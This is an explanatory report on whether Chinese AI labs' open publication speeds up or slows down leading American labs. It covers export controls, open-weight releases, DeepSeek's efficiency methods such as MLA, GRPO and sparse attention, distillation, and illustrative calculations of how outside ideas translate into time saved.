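# Do Chinese AI labs speed up or slow down frontier AI, and what does a lag of a few months mean?

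## The question and the background it needs

Chinese AI companies build models that come close to the best American ones, usually some months later, and many of them publish the finished model for anyone to download. People who study AI progress disagree about how this affects the leading American labs (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google). Would those labs reach a given capability earlier or later if Chinese labs did not exist, or if Chinese labs kept working but stopped publishing?

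An exchange on the forum LessWrong in May 2025 contains the core of the disagreement. In *Archimedes's Shortform*, the pseudonymous user Archimedes (2025) suggested that American limits on chip sales to China may be speeding up AI worldwide, because labs short of chips work on efficiency and publish their techniques, which American labs then apply with far more hardware. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that chips for running experiments are one of the main drivers of better methods, perhaps the main one. He argued that a Chinese lab with fewer chips therefore makes slower progress overall, and thought its focus on efficiency was unlikely to make up for the loss. Archimedes conceded that Greenblatt was probably right, but did not know how to quantify the tradeoff.

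The answer depends largely on which alternative world we compare with ours. Without any Chinese labs, American labs would lose a source of ideas and a set of rivals, but they would gain hardware. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises on careers and AI risk, points out that most of the chips Chinese firms now buy or rent would go to American customers instead. If Chinese labs merely stopped publishing, American labs would lose the ideas but still face most of the rivalry. Some of the pressure on prices would also disappear. Once anyone can host a model, the cost of renting chips limits what its developer can charge, as *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out about DeepSeek's best-known model. Archimedes and Greenblatt were instead comparing two worlds in which Chinese labs publish but have more chips in one than in the other.

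### Speed, numbers and lag

Discussions of whether China is "catching up" often mix three questions. The first is whether Chinese labs speed up or slow down the leader. The second is how many companies and countries can work near the frontier (the most capable AI models at a given date, released or not). The third is how long the lag is, meaning the time between the leader and the follower reaching the same level of capability.

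Chinese labs can change the leader's speed only by changing what the leader knows, what it can spend or what it decides to do. Their effect on the number of capable developers is easier to see. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American labs with a changing group of dozens in China. The analyst Nathan Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), observed in November 2025 that many Chinese companies had come roughly level with the best openly available models in only six months, and that some had begun only after DeepSeek's success. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports one explanation second-hand, which is that DeepSeek supplies a strong base model and the others close the remaining gap with further training of their own.

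Developers outside China also build on Chinese models. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives the example of Rakuten AI 3.0, the largest Japanese model when it launched in March 2026. Its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built on Alibaba's Qwen. Neither case is evidence about whether OpenAI moved faster.

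In the autumn of 2026, most estimates of the lag were around half a year. The lag is easy to confuse with the capability gap, which is the difference in measured ability between leader and follower on one date, in points on some scale. Rankings are a third measure, and they change quickly. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). It fell because newer American models overtook it.

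The three quantities can move independently. If every Chinese lab cut its lag to one month purely by copying, many more developers would be near the frontier, but the leader might be no faster than before. If a lab two years behind published one idea that saved the leader months of experiments, the leader would speed up and the lag might grow.

They also matter for different decisions. Forecasts of when a capability will arrive depend on the leader's speed, while the difficulty of containing a dangerous capability depends more on how many developers have it. The lag matters most for pacing, the proposal to slow frontier development so that safety work and oversight can keep up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* starts from that claim.

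### Terms

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run, but its developer may keep the training data and code private. It can therefore be less open than an open-source model, as the Stanford computer scientist James Landay stresses in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

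Compute is the computing power a lab has for experiments, training and serving users. The top American labs have roughly 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, according to an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* Money is part of the reason. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, testified to Congress in April 2026 that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

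Algorithmic progress means improving methods so that the same capability takes less compute. For example, DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each pass, so it takes much less compute to run than its size suggests.

Idea flow is the movement of research findings from one lab to another, through papers, released models, staff or rumour. It runs in both directions between the US and China, and also between American rivals. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* lists some ordinary routes, including talking to a competitor's model, reading the documents that accompany it, and hiring away the people who built it. Open weights are another route. When Moonshot published Kimi K3, competitors could learn from its configuration file how many layers of each type it used, without running any experiments. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports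 that 69 of the model's 93 layers use a low-compute mechanism that keeps a fixed-size memory of the text so far, while the other 24 can look back over all of the text.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The "student" may learn from the "teacher's" answers, its judgments about which answers are better, or its reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes the reasoning as especially valuable because it can contain information that the final answer omits. Distillation is common and legal, but American agencies and companies accuse Chinese labs of using it on an industrial scale and in breach of the companies' terms of service.

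Drafting is a broader term than distillation. It covers all the ways a follower saves effort by staying close behind a leader, as a cyclist does in another rider's slipstream. Besides distilling, a follower can adopt an efficiency gain that someone else has proven, or wait a few months and buy the same training data for much less.

Export controls are rules that require a licence to sell certain goods abroad. In October 2022 the US government applied them to the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them, with China as the main target. It has since tightened the rules several times and loosened them at least once. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the controls, announced that it would review licence applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review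 Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off buying these chips.

For years the controls left a gap. A rule of October 2023 barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not expressly address whether renting out the chips' computing power counted. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese firms could not buy the best chips but apparently could rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore. In one case from 2025, 80,000 Hours reports, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with their training data on hard drives in suitcases, because sending it over the internet could have taken months.

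BIS moved to close the gap in November 2026. Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip capacity equivalent here to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The limit also applies across linked data centres, and to chips already in place if their use changes (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), existing providers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

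### The Chinese developers and what they publish

China's main AI developers are a few technology giants, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and startups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. Many Chinese labs started by building on Llama, the open-weight model from the American company Meta. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) describes how they moved to building their own models within about two years of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

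Release practices differ from company to company, and publishing weights is a separate act from publishing an account of how the model works.

DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou, released its R1 model with open weights. Its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares two sizes of the newer V4 model, in several reasoning modes, with open and closed rival models.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and released the weights on 26 July. At 2.8 trillion parameters, it was then the largest open-weight release. Zhipu, which now does business as Z.ai, makes the GLM series and also publishes weights. *J-tau* (2026), a paper on a Japanese benchmark, lists Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 among the models available for download.

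Alibaba long released the weights of many Qwen models but kept its top "Max" tier closed. On 13 August 2026, it published the weights of a Max-level model for the first time, as Internet Info Agency's *Alibaba Cloud Open-Sources Qwen3.8-2.4T Model Weights* (2026) reported. According to Qwen's model page, the hosted version, Qwen3.8-Max, still has features that the open weights lack, such as image input.

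ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the main exception. Through 2025 it generally kept its strongest Doubao models closed and published weights only for smaller ones. Its chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, so it has less need for others to host its models in order to reach the public. Tencent is in between. It has released some Hunyuan models openly and offers others only through its own services.

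A company that is short of chips has a commercial reason to give away an expensive model. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other companies could serve the model on their own machines, while Moonshot kept selling access to its version. Government support has also helped, but according to the Stanford brief, it isn't guaranteed to continue, and the long-term viability of the business models is uncertain. Chinese labs could therefore end up publishing much less.

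### Chronology

- October 2022: the US restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1.
- April 2026: DeepSeek previews V4.
- June 2026: Z.ai releases GLM-5.2.
- July 2026: Moonshot releases Kimi K3.
- August 2026: Alibaba publishes the weights of its top Qwen model.
- September 2026: three US agencies accuse six Chinese developers of industrial-scale distillation, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).
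- October 2026: Anthropic describes stronger defences against distillation. OpenAI describes its own by late November.
- 19 November 2026: the American rule on chip rental takes effect.

### Four positions

One view is that Chinese openness speeds up Western labs, because published methods and models reach companies with far more compute to exploit them. Another is that Chinese labs mostly follow, and take far more from the American frontier than they add to it. A third is that human ideas from outside a lab will stop mattering once automated research arrives, with AI systems doing a substantial part of the work of designing, running and interpreting AI experiments. A fourth is that rivalry and price competition affect the leaders' pace more than any exchange of ideas does.

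## The case that Chinese open publication speeds up Western labs

The argument that Chinese openness helps Western labs is that Chinese labs are short of chips, so they look for more efficient methods and publish what works, and Western labs with far more chips then apply those methods at a larger scale. Archimedes saw this as a division of labour in which American companies can concentrate on experiments and scaling and in effect leave efficiency research to Chinese labs, which need it more. Archimedes also claimed that Google and OpenAI benefit far more from DeepSeek than from Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open-weight models.

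A percentage saving is worth more to a lab with more hardware. Suppose a Chinese lab publishes a method that lets anyone do the same work with 10% less compute. The Chinese lab frees up a tenth of its chips. An American lab with 16 times the compute (the Institute for Progress estimate) frees up 1.6 times the Chinese lab's entire stock. The American lab benefits only if it did not already have an equally good method, which is the main point in dispute.

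Published reports also save labs from running experiments that someone else has already run. Lambert's *How open model ecosystems compound* (2026) cites two estimates, from the nonprofit lab Ai2 and the research group Epoch AI, that about 80% of the compute behind a leading model goes into research and development rather than the final training run, though the margin of error is wide. If most of that compute goes into trial and error, a competitor's detailed report is valuable because it shows that an idea works in a large model, so other labs can use less compute testing it. Lambert calls this "de-risking" and thinks it helps Chinese labs keep going for longer than outsiders expect. He is more doubtful about the benefit to the leading American labs. They can read the same reports, but they are probably some months ahead, so they often have less to learn.

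### Whether a shortage of chips leads to efficiency research

Some evidence supports the first step. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, tracked what Chinese researchers worked on before and after the export controls of October 2022. After the controls, Chinese researchers put relatively more emphasis on topics that save compute, including compressing models, running finished models more efficiently, retraining only a small part of a model, and running models on phones and other small devices.

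The same study counted how often developers made their own copies, or "forks", of language-model software around major American policy events. Weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project associated with China and by 0.012 per American project. The difference was largest around export controls that directly limited access to advanced chips.

Jin and colleagues describe these patterns as consistent with a response to the controls, which is a weaker claim than saying the controls caused them. ChatGPT came out a month after the October 2022 rules, and many Chinese companies then rushed to build language models, so some of the new interest in running models cheaply would probably have come without the controls.

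*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), written by DeepSeek's engineers, gives a more direct account of how the company designed its V3 model to suit the chips it had, 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market to comply with the American export rules at the time. But the paper contrasts DeepSeek with companies that own tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, including Alibaba and ByteDance as well as Google, xAI and Meta. DeepSeek was therefore short of chips partly because it was a small company, and would have had reasons to use chips efficiently even without export controls.

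### Multi-head latent attention

DeepSeek's best-known methods each reduce the use of a particular computing resource. Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model, reduces the memory a model needs while answering.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It produces each new token using a mechanism called attention, which draws on information from the earlier ones. For each earlier token, the model computes a "key", used to calculate how relevant that token is, and a "value", which holds the information to take from it if it is relevant. The system stores these in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again at every step. The cache grows with every token, and in long conversations the chip can spend more time fetching stored numbers from memory than doing calculations.

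In standard attention, many "heads" work in parallel, each with its own keys and values. With *n* heads, *d* numbers per head and *l* layers, the cache holds 2 × *n* × *d* × *l* numbers per token. MLA compresses the keys and values of all the heads into one much shorter list and stores it with a small amount of extra data about the token's position. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) puts the cache in DeepSeek-V2 at 4.5 × *d* × *l* numbers per token, regardless of the number of heads. For a model with 64 heads, the standard design would store about 28 times as much.

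The saving over competing models is smaller because they already used other methods to shrink the cache. In Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, groups of attention heads share keys and values. Zhao and colleagues report 516 kilobytes per token for the largest Llama 3.1 model, 328 for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 70 for DeepSeek-V3. For a text of 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, the cache takes up about 52 gigabytes for Llama and 7 for DeepSeek. The models also differ in size and number of layers, so MLA does not explain the whole gap.

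Adopting the method still takes some testing. DeepSeek reported that MLA gave better results than standard attention, which surprised Wang and Kantarcioglu because compression normally loses information. They suspect the improvement came from a change in how the model tracks the position of tokens, but they found no published experiment that tested this change separately.

### Group relative policy optimization

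Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) reduces the computing resources needed for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts many problems and a scoring system rewards the good answers. An established algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains the language model alongside a second model, called a "value model", which estimates how well an unfinished answer is likely to turn out. The algorithm compares the actual reward with this estimate to decide which behaviour to encourage. The value model is usually another copy of the language model, so it takes up a lot of memory. It is also hard to train, because the reward often arrives only when the answer is complete.

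GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper, removes the value model. The language model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the algorithm grades each answer against the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes four answers to a maths problem and one is right. The right answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the right one.

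According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO needs two copies of the model in memory instead of three: the one being trained and a fixed reference copy that keeps it from drifting too far. The drawback is that labs usually have to generate many more answers per question, because the grades are only useful when there are enough answers to compare.

### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

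MLA makes each stored token smaller, but the model still has to compare every new token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work of attention. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which reduces the number of full comparisons. A small component called the "lightning indexer" gives each earlier token a quick relevance score, and the model then applies full attention only to the tokens with the highest scores. If it kept 2,000 of 100,000 tokens, for example, it would make 2% of the full comparisons for the next token.

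The method does not entirely remove the problem of length, because the indexer still has to score every earlier token. According to *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026), the work in the main attention step now grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the indexer's work still grows with the square of the length. The indexer uses little compute because it has few heads and works with much shorter lists of numbers. DeepSeek also runs it at low numerical precision.

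Other labs could copy this method fairly easily. It was the only change to the model's architecture since the previous version, and DeepSeek added it by continuing to train an existing model. The company also published working code to settle any ambiguity in the paper.

### Adoption by other Chinese labs and Western open developers

Other developers have clearly used or built on these methods, though the evidence is much better for companies that publish.

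Chinese labs borrow from each other openly. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026), from the LongCat model team at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, presents a new way of indexing tokens and cites DeepSeek's version. *Gated Sparse Attention* combines DeepSeek's method with a gating technique that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next already uses. In the original tests, gating reduced the share of attention that models give to the first token, mostly to no purpose, from 47% to under 5%. This borrowing makes Chinese labs faster and may shorten their lag, but it has no direct effect on the American leaders.

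The clearest American example is Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI. In July 2026 it released Inkling, an open-weight model it had trained from scratch. According to the newsletter article *Thinking Machine Lab's Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI*, Inkling uses the "mixture of experts" design from DeepSeek-V3. Such a model contains many small sub-networks, or experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek's version uses a large number of small experts, plus some shared experts that process every token. This saves a lot of compute. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

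Thinking Machines Lab's own description, in its *Inkling Model Card* (2026), fits this account but doesn't confirm where the design came from. The card lists 256 experts, with each token sent to six of them, plus two shared experts.

Inkling also learned from the output of a Chinese model. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines had used data generated by open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model design, places this data in the first step of post-training, when Inkling learned from example answers. Most of the later compute went into reinforcement learning. The model card describes some of the training data as "synthetically generated or augmented" and does not mention Kimi as a source.

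Inkling performs about as well as Kimi K2.5, the Chinese model that was used to help train it. In the company's own tests, Inkling scored 54.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems, compared with 50.7% for Kimi K2.5 and 80% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, Inkling scored 29.7% without tools, compared with 29.4% for Kimi K2.5 and 53.3% for Fable 5. Chinese work probably saved the company, an American newcomer, time and money. But Inkling did not advance the frontier, so it is weak evidence that Chinese work speeds up the leading labs.

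### Adoption by Western researchers

Western researchers outside the leading labs use Chinese models widely. The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) summarises WIRED's analysis of more than 5,000 papers from NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Qwen models were involved in more than 60 papers by American authors. Meta's Llama models were central to an even larger number of papers from Chinese institutions, more than 100.

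Jin and colleagues found that researchers at American companies also refer to Chinese models in their papers, but American patents hardly ever mention them. Jin and colleagues think patents understate how much companies use these models, because lawyers and compliance staff may prefer not to name a Chinese product. That is plausible, though some companies may test Chinese models in research and sell products that don't depend on them. A researcher who runs an experiment on Qwen has not necessarily adopted anything Alibaba invented.

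In TechCrunch's *Databricks co-founder argues US must go open source to beat China*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the American software company Databricks, says AI PhD students at Berkeley and Stanford will tell you they read "twice as many interesting AI ideas" from Chinese companies as from American ones in the previous year. This is a second-hand impression, and it compares only what companies publish. If American companies keep their best ideas secret, Chinese companies will account for more of what students read even if they invent less. Still, some of these students will take what they have read to jobs at the leading labs.

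### What is known about the closed labs

The argument depends most on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the hardest labs to check. They keep the detailed designs of their flagship models secret, so outsiders can't tell whether those models use MLA, GRPO or sparse attention, or whether the labs had private equivalents before DeepSeek published.

Company statements do little to settle whether Chinese open publication speeds up Western labs. In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, Dario Amodei wrote that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good" that benefits businesses, developers and researchers. He said Chinese models were close to American ones largely because of distillation from the American models, and did not discuss whether Anthropic had learned anything from Chinese papers. He was arguing for tighter limits on chip sales and distillation, so he had little reason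 to bring it up.

The leading labs have very likely gained something from Chinese open publication. *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI* describes the benefits of Chinese open releases as "global by default", and a lab with thousands of researchers can easily assign a few to read and test each new paper. Even a method that doesn't suit a lab's own models may suggest a better one. But the lead of several months that Lambert mentions gives some reason to expect the gain to be fairly small.

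### An illustrative calculation

To translate a share of ideas into time, suppose that a leading lab makes 100 units of progress in 12 months and that 10 of those units depend on outside ideas (the numbers are invented). Without those ideas it would make 90 units a year, or 7.5 a month, and would need 13.3 months to make 100. Losing a tenth of its progress would therefore delay the lab by about 40 days for each year's worth of progress.

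Without outside ideas, the time a lab needs to make a year's progress is 12 months divided by the share of progress that remains. If outside ideas supplied 5% of the progress, the lab would need about 12.6 months without them. If they supplied 20%, it would need 15 months.

Chinese publications are only part of the outside supply, since labs also learn from universities and from each other. If a third of the 10 units came from China, a year's progress would take 12.4 months without them, a delay of less than two weeks.

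The example leaves out some things that would change the answer. A lab that lost access to outside ideas would work out some of them itself, which would shorten the delay. But a method that saves compute frees up chips for more experiments, so losing it early could also slow later progress. The share may change too. It would fall, for instance, if AI systems inside the leading labs began to produce most of the new ideas.

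Even so, the example makes a small speedup look more plausible than a large one. Chinese publications would save the leaders a few weeks a year if they supplied a few percent of the leaders' progress. To save several months a year, they would have to supply a fifth or more (a fifth would save three months), which is hard to reconcile with the view that the leaders are already ahead on most methods.

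### New directions and duplicated work

The share depends on what Western labs would have discovered by themselves. Archimedes described an extreme case where Chinese research exactly duplicates Western research. In that case, Chinese labs add nothing to global progress unless they get results first. If an American lab would have found a method in June and a Chinese lab publishes it in March, the American lab gains at most three months on that method. It gains almost nothing if it already had the method in January.

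Most of the benefit to Western labs comes from research they would not have done, or would have done much later. Duplicated work still has some value, because a second lab's success gives more confidence that a method works on other hardware and data, and a careful report may include details the first lab missed.

Export controls reduce the total amount of research Chinese labs do, because with fewer chips they can run fewer experiments. But the shortage may also push them towards research directions that Western labs neglect, so a larger share of their research may be new to everyone else.

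The second effect outweighs the first only if the share of findings that are new to Western labs grows by a larger factor than the total shrinks. Suppose, using made-up figures, that Chinese labs with plenty of chips would publish 100 useful findings a year, 20 of them new to Western labs. If export controls cut the total to 60 but pushed the labs into less familiar areas, so that 40% of the findings were new, Western labs would gain 24 new findings instead of 20. If the controls cut the total to 40, the same 40% would give them only 16.

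Greenblatt expected the loss of experiments to outweigh any such gain. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, also addresses the claim that export controls force Chinese labs to innovate. Anthropic accepts that these labs are innovating, but argues that their innovations have not made up for their lack of compute. This argument is mainly about how fast China advances. It could be correct even if American labs had made good use of every efficiency method DeepSeek published.

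Export controls on chips leave more chips for American customers, so faster American progress after the controls would not by itself show that Chinese efficiency research was the cause.

### Whether Chinese labs will keep publishing

The argument also assumes that Chinese labs will keep publishing. Anthropic claimed in May 2026 that they "seem to be moving away from open source" and keeping their best models proprietary. Two months earlier, Ngor Luong, an analyst at a commission that advises the US Congress on China, had described China as going "all in" on open models. Luong's *Two Loops* (2026) reported that most Chinese labs published both code and weights. The ChinAI newsletter's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accused Anthropic of being unwilling to consider contradictory evidence, though it was criticizing the company's writing on China in general.

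Alibaba is the best evidence for Anthropic's claim. Jordamøn (2026), in *The open-source runway*, traces the company's shift toward closed models to September 2025, when it released Qwen3-Max without weights. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* dates the closed "Max" line to January 2025. In the spring of 2026, Alibaba released three closed models within three days, for image generation, mixed media and tasks that require a series of actions. Its newer video models were also closed. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* describes Qwen3.7-Max as continuing this shift, though Alibaba kept publishing the weights of smaller models.

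Much of the reason is financial. Jordamøn reports that Alibaba wants $100 billion a year in cloud revenue within five years. Open models had attracted a very large number of developers, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, argued that those who ran Qwen on their own machines would also need cloud services for larger jobs. Once a company has those developers, it can earn more by charging for its best model than by letting other cloud providers host it.

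Alibaba then changed course twice in about three months. It opened Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, but made Qwen4-Max, released on 16 November, available only through its own service. Qatar Day's *Alibaba Launches New Qwen4-Max AI Model with Advanced Coding Capabilities* (2026) reported that Alibaba planned a smaller version and had strengthened safety measures amid concern about the cybersecurity risks of open-weight models.

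The missing explanation of Qwen4-Max's design may slow the spread of ideas more than the missing weights do. According to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026), the model has the same total size as Qwen3.8-Max but uses 25% fewer parameters for each token. Alibaba says the average cost of a task in its own tests fell by about 60%. It says the new architecture changes attention and other components, but at launch it had not published a technical report describing those changes. Western labs could copy these efficiency gains if Alibaba explained them.

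Other Chinese labs have remained more open. After publishing its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026, Z.ai declared that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people", as Fortune (2026) reported. DeepSeek published a report on V4, and *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) lists a Moonshot paper on Kimi K3 in its references. President Xi Jinping also called for open-source development at that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference. By early December 2026, Alibaba had closed its best model again, but DeepSeek, the company behind MLA, GRPO and sparse attention, was still publishing its methods.

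Labs that publish can still keep some of their work private. Lambert notes that AI companies often build better internal versions of open tools. He knew of no truly open recipe for large-scale reinforcement learning on mixture-of-experts models, although many of the strongest open models are of this type. The published files of such a model do not show how its developer trained it.

Chinese companies could also delay publication without stopping it. If they kept their best methods private for six months and then released them with a smaller model, smaller developers would still benefit. The leading American labs would gain much less, because they would be more likely to have the methods already.

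## The case that Chinese labs mostly follow

Chinese labs have far fewer chips than their American rivals, so they can run fewer experiments. People who see them as followers conclude that they find fewer new methods to publish, and that they stay within months of the frontier largely by using work American labs have already done. If they are right, the American leaders would lose few ideas without Chinese labs, while Chinese labs would fall well behind if they could no longer learn from American models.

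### Why compute leads to new methods

Researchers rarely know in advance which change to a model will help, and a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. A lab therefore has to train many test models, some of them expensive. With more chips, it can try more ideas at once, at sizes closer to that of the final model. Anthropic describes a loop in which more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better methods, which get more out of every chip. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it wants tighter limits on China's access to chips, but Ryan Greenblatt made the central point a year earlier in his reply to Archimedes.

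AI companies had recently added both staff and chips, and Greenblatt thought the chips had contributed more to algorithmic progress. He thought this because staff numbers had grown more slowly than compute, additional hires were somewhat weaker, and research is hard to divide among more people. He still thought staff mattered, and guessed that weaker employees, and maybe weaker management, held Meta back substantially.

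Another user, cubefox, replied that chips may have contributed more only because companies added more of them. Cubefox argued that an American company with twice the chips would not necessarily beat a Chinese company with twice the researchers, and that lower wages in China make it realistic to hire that many. Greenblatt agreed that labour is probably somewhat more important than chips. But he thought that companies need faster researchers, and that hiring more of them is a poor substitute because people work in parallel much less well than chips do.

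He also guessed that AI companies would value doubling their compute about as much as having their researchers work 1.6 times as fast, though he found 1.35 times plausible too. He thought well-enforced export controls could plausibly leave Chinese companies with a third of the compute they would otherwise have, or less in the longer term.

Together, his guesses imply that the controls would hurt a Chinese lab roughly as much as making every researcher take 1.6 to 2.1 times as long over the same work. Cutting compute to a third is about 1.58 halvings, because 2^1.58 is about 3. If each halving does as much harm as slowing researchers by a factor of 1.6, the total slowdown is 1.6^1.58, or about 2.1. With the lower figure of 1.35, it is about 1.6.

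The same arithmetic gives a very rough estimate of the share of findings that Chinese labs could contribute. The Institute for Progress estimates a sixteenfold gap in compute, which is four halvings. At Greenblatt's rates, that is equivalent to researchers working 3.3 to 6.6 times more slowly, though extending the rates this far is speculative because they describe changes from the companies' current position. If the two countries' labs had equally many researchers of equal ability, and findings fell in proportion to speed, Chinese labs would still produce 13% to 23% of the combined total. The share that helps American labs would be smaller, because some findings would duplicate American work and others would stay unpublished. A very large handicap in compute is therefore compatible with a useful share of a few percent, which would be enough to save the leaders a few weeks a year.

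These guesses don't settle whether the chip limits slow global progress as well as China's, a question Archimedes left open. They also don't show which Chinese findings American labs would have missed.

### Three ways to keep up with fewer chips

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), the fullest treatment of the question, examines whether labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete by using it more efficiently. These labs could invent better methods faster than the leaders, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. The gap narrows only if an approach helps the labs with less compute more than it helps the leaders. If both learn to do the same work with half the compute, the leaders keep their tenfold advantage.

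A gap in compute pushes the labs with less of it towards efficiency research, and it may also make the leading labs more cautious. A frontier lab may prefer training recipes it already trusts, because its training runs are many times larger and it loses more money when a new recipe fails.

Epoch AI still expects the richer labs to invent faster, because they can run more experiments and probably have the best researchers. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. Some methods also save proportionally more compute in larger training runs, so a lab with more chips may gain more from an idea even if a smaller lab thought of it.

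Richer labs also have the better track record. OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, the "scaling laws" that predict how performance improves with compute, and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI concedes that these inventions may not have needed much compute. If so, the companies' success would be due more to their researchers than to their chips.

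Chinese labs may also follow American products in deciding what to build. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* credits Chinese labs with leading the world in efficiency research, but argues that they mostly use it to build products that imitate American ones. An unnamed source told the newsletter that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if ChatGPT had not appeared. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it closed the gap between originality and imitation.

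Copying takes fewer resources than inventing, and it can be fast. Researchers talk to each other, change employers and reconstruct methods from what companies have made public. Sometimes they only need to know that something is possible. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, it released few details, but a small academic team built a similar system within seven months. The copy scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about half the compute.

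Reasoning models spread in a similar way. OpenAI released the first, o1, and several labs followed within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10^24 operations and that OpenAI used perhaps ten times as many for o1, though it calls the o1 figure speculative. Epoch had also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. If that is right, American rivals can copy at least as quickly as Chinese ones.

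Even a lab that knew a rival's method perfectly would lag behind, because if its new training run takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve. MiniMax and Zhipu, two of the smaller Chinese developers, still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which they would not need to do if copying methods were enough.

Epoch AI also looked to economics research for the size of such spillovers. One study found that when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's own market value rises by 2% to 3%. Epoch AI acknowledges that the comparison is loose, but the finding doesn't suggest spillovers large enough to replace nine-tenths of a lab's chips.

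American labs can copy Chinese ones too, especially when the Chinese models are open. Epoch AI's argument partly supports the case for Chinese openness, because if copying doesn't favour the poorer side, the richer side must also be gaining from it.

### What one model can learn from another's answers

Distillation mainly helps followers, because a leader has no stronger model to learn from. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, reinforcement learning and related techniques now take more than half of American firms' computing resources, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower can train on the resulting models' answers without repeating all the trial and error of reinforcement learning.

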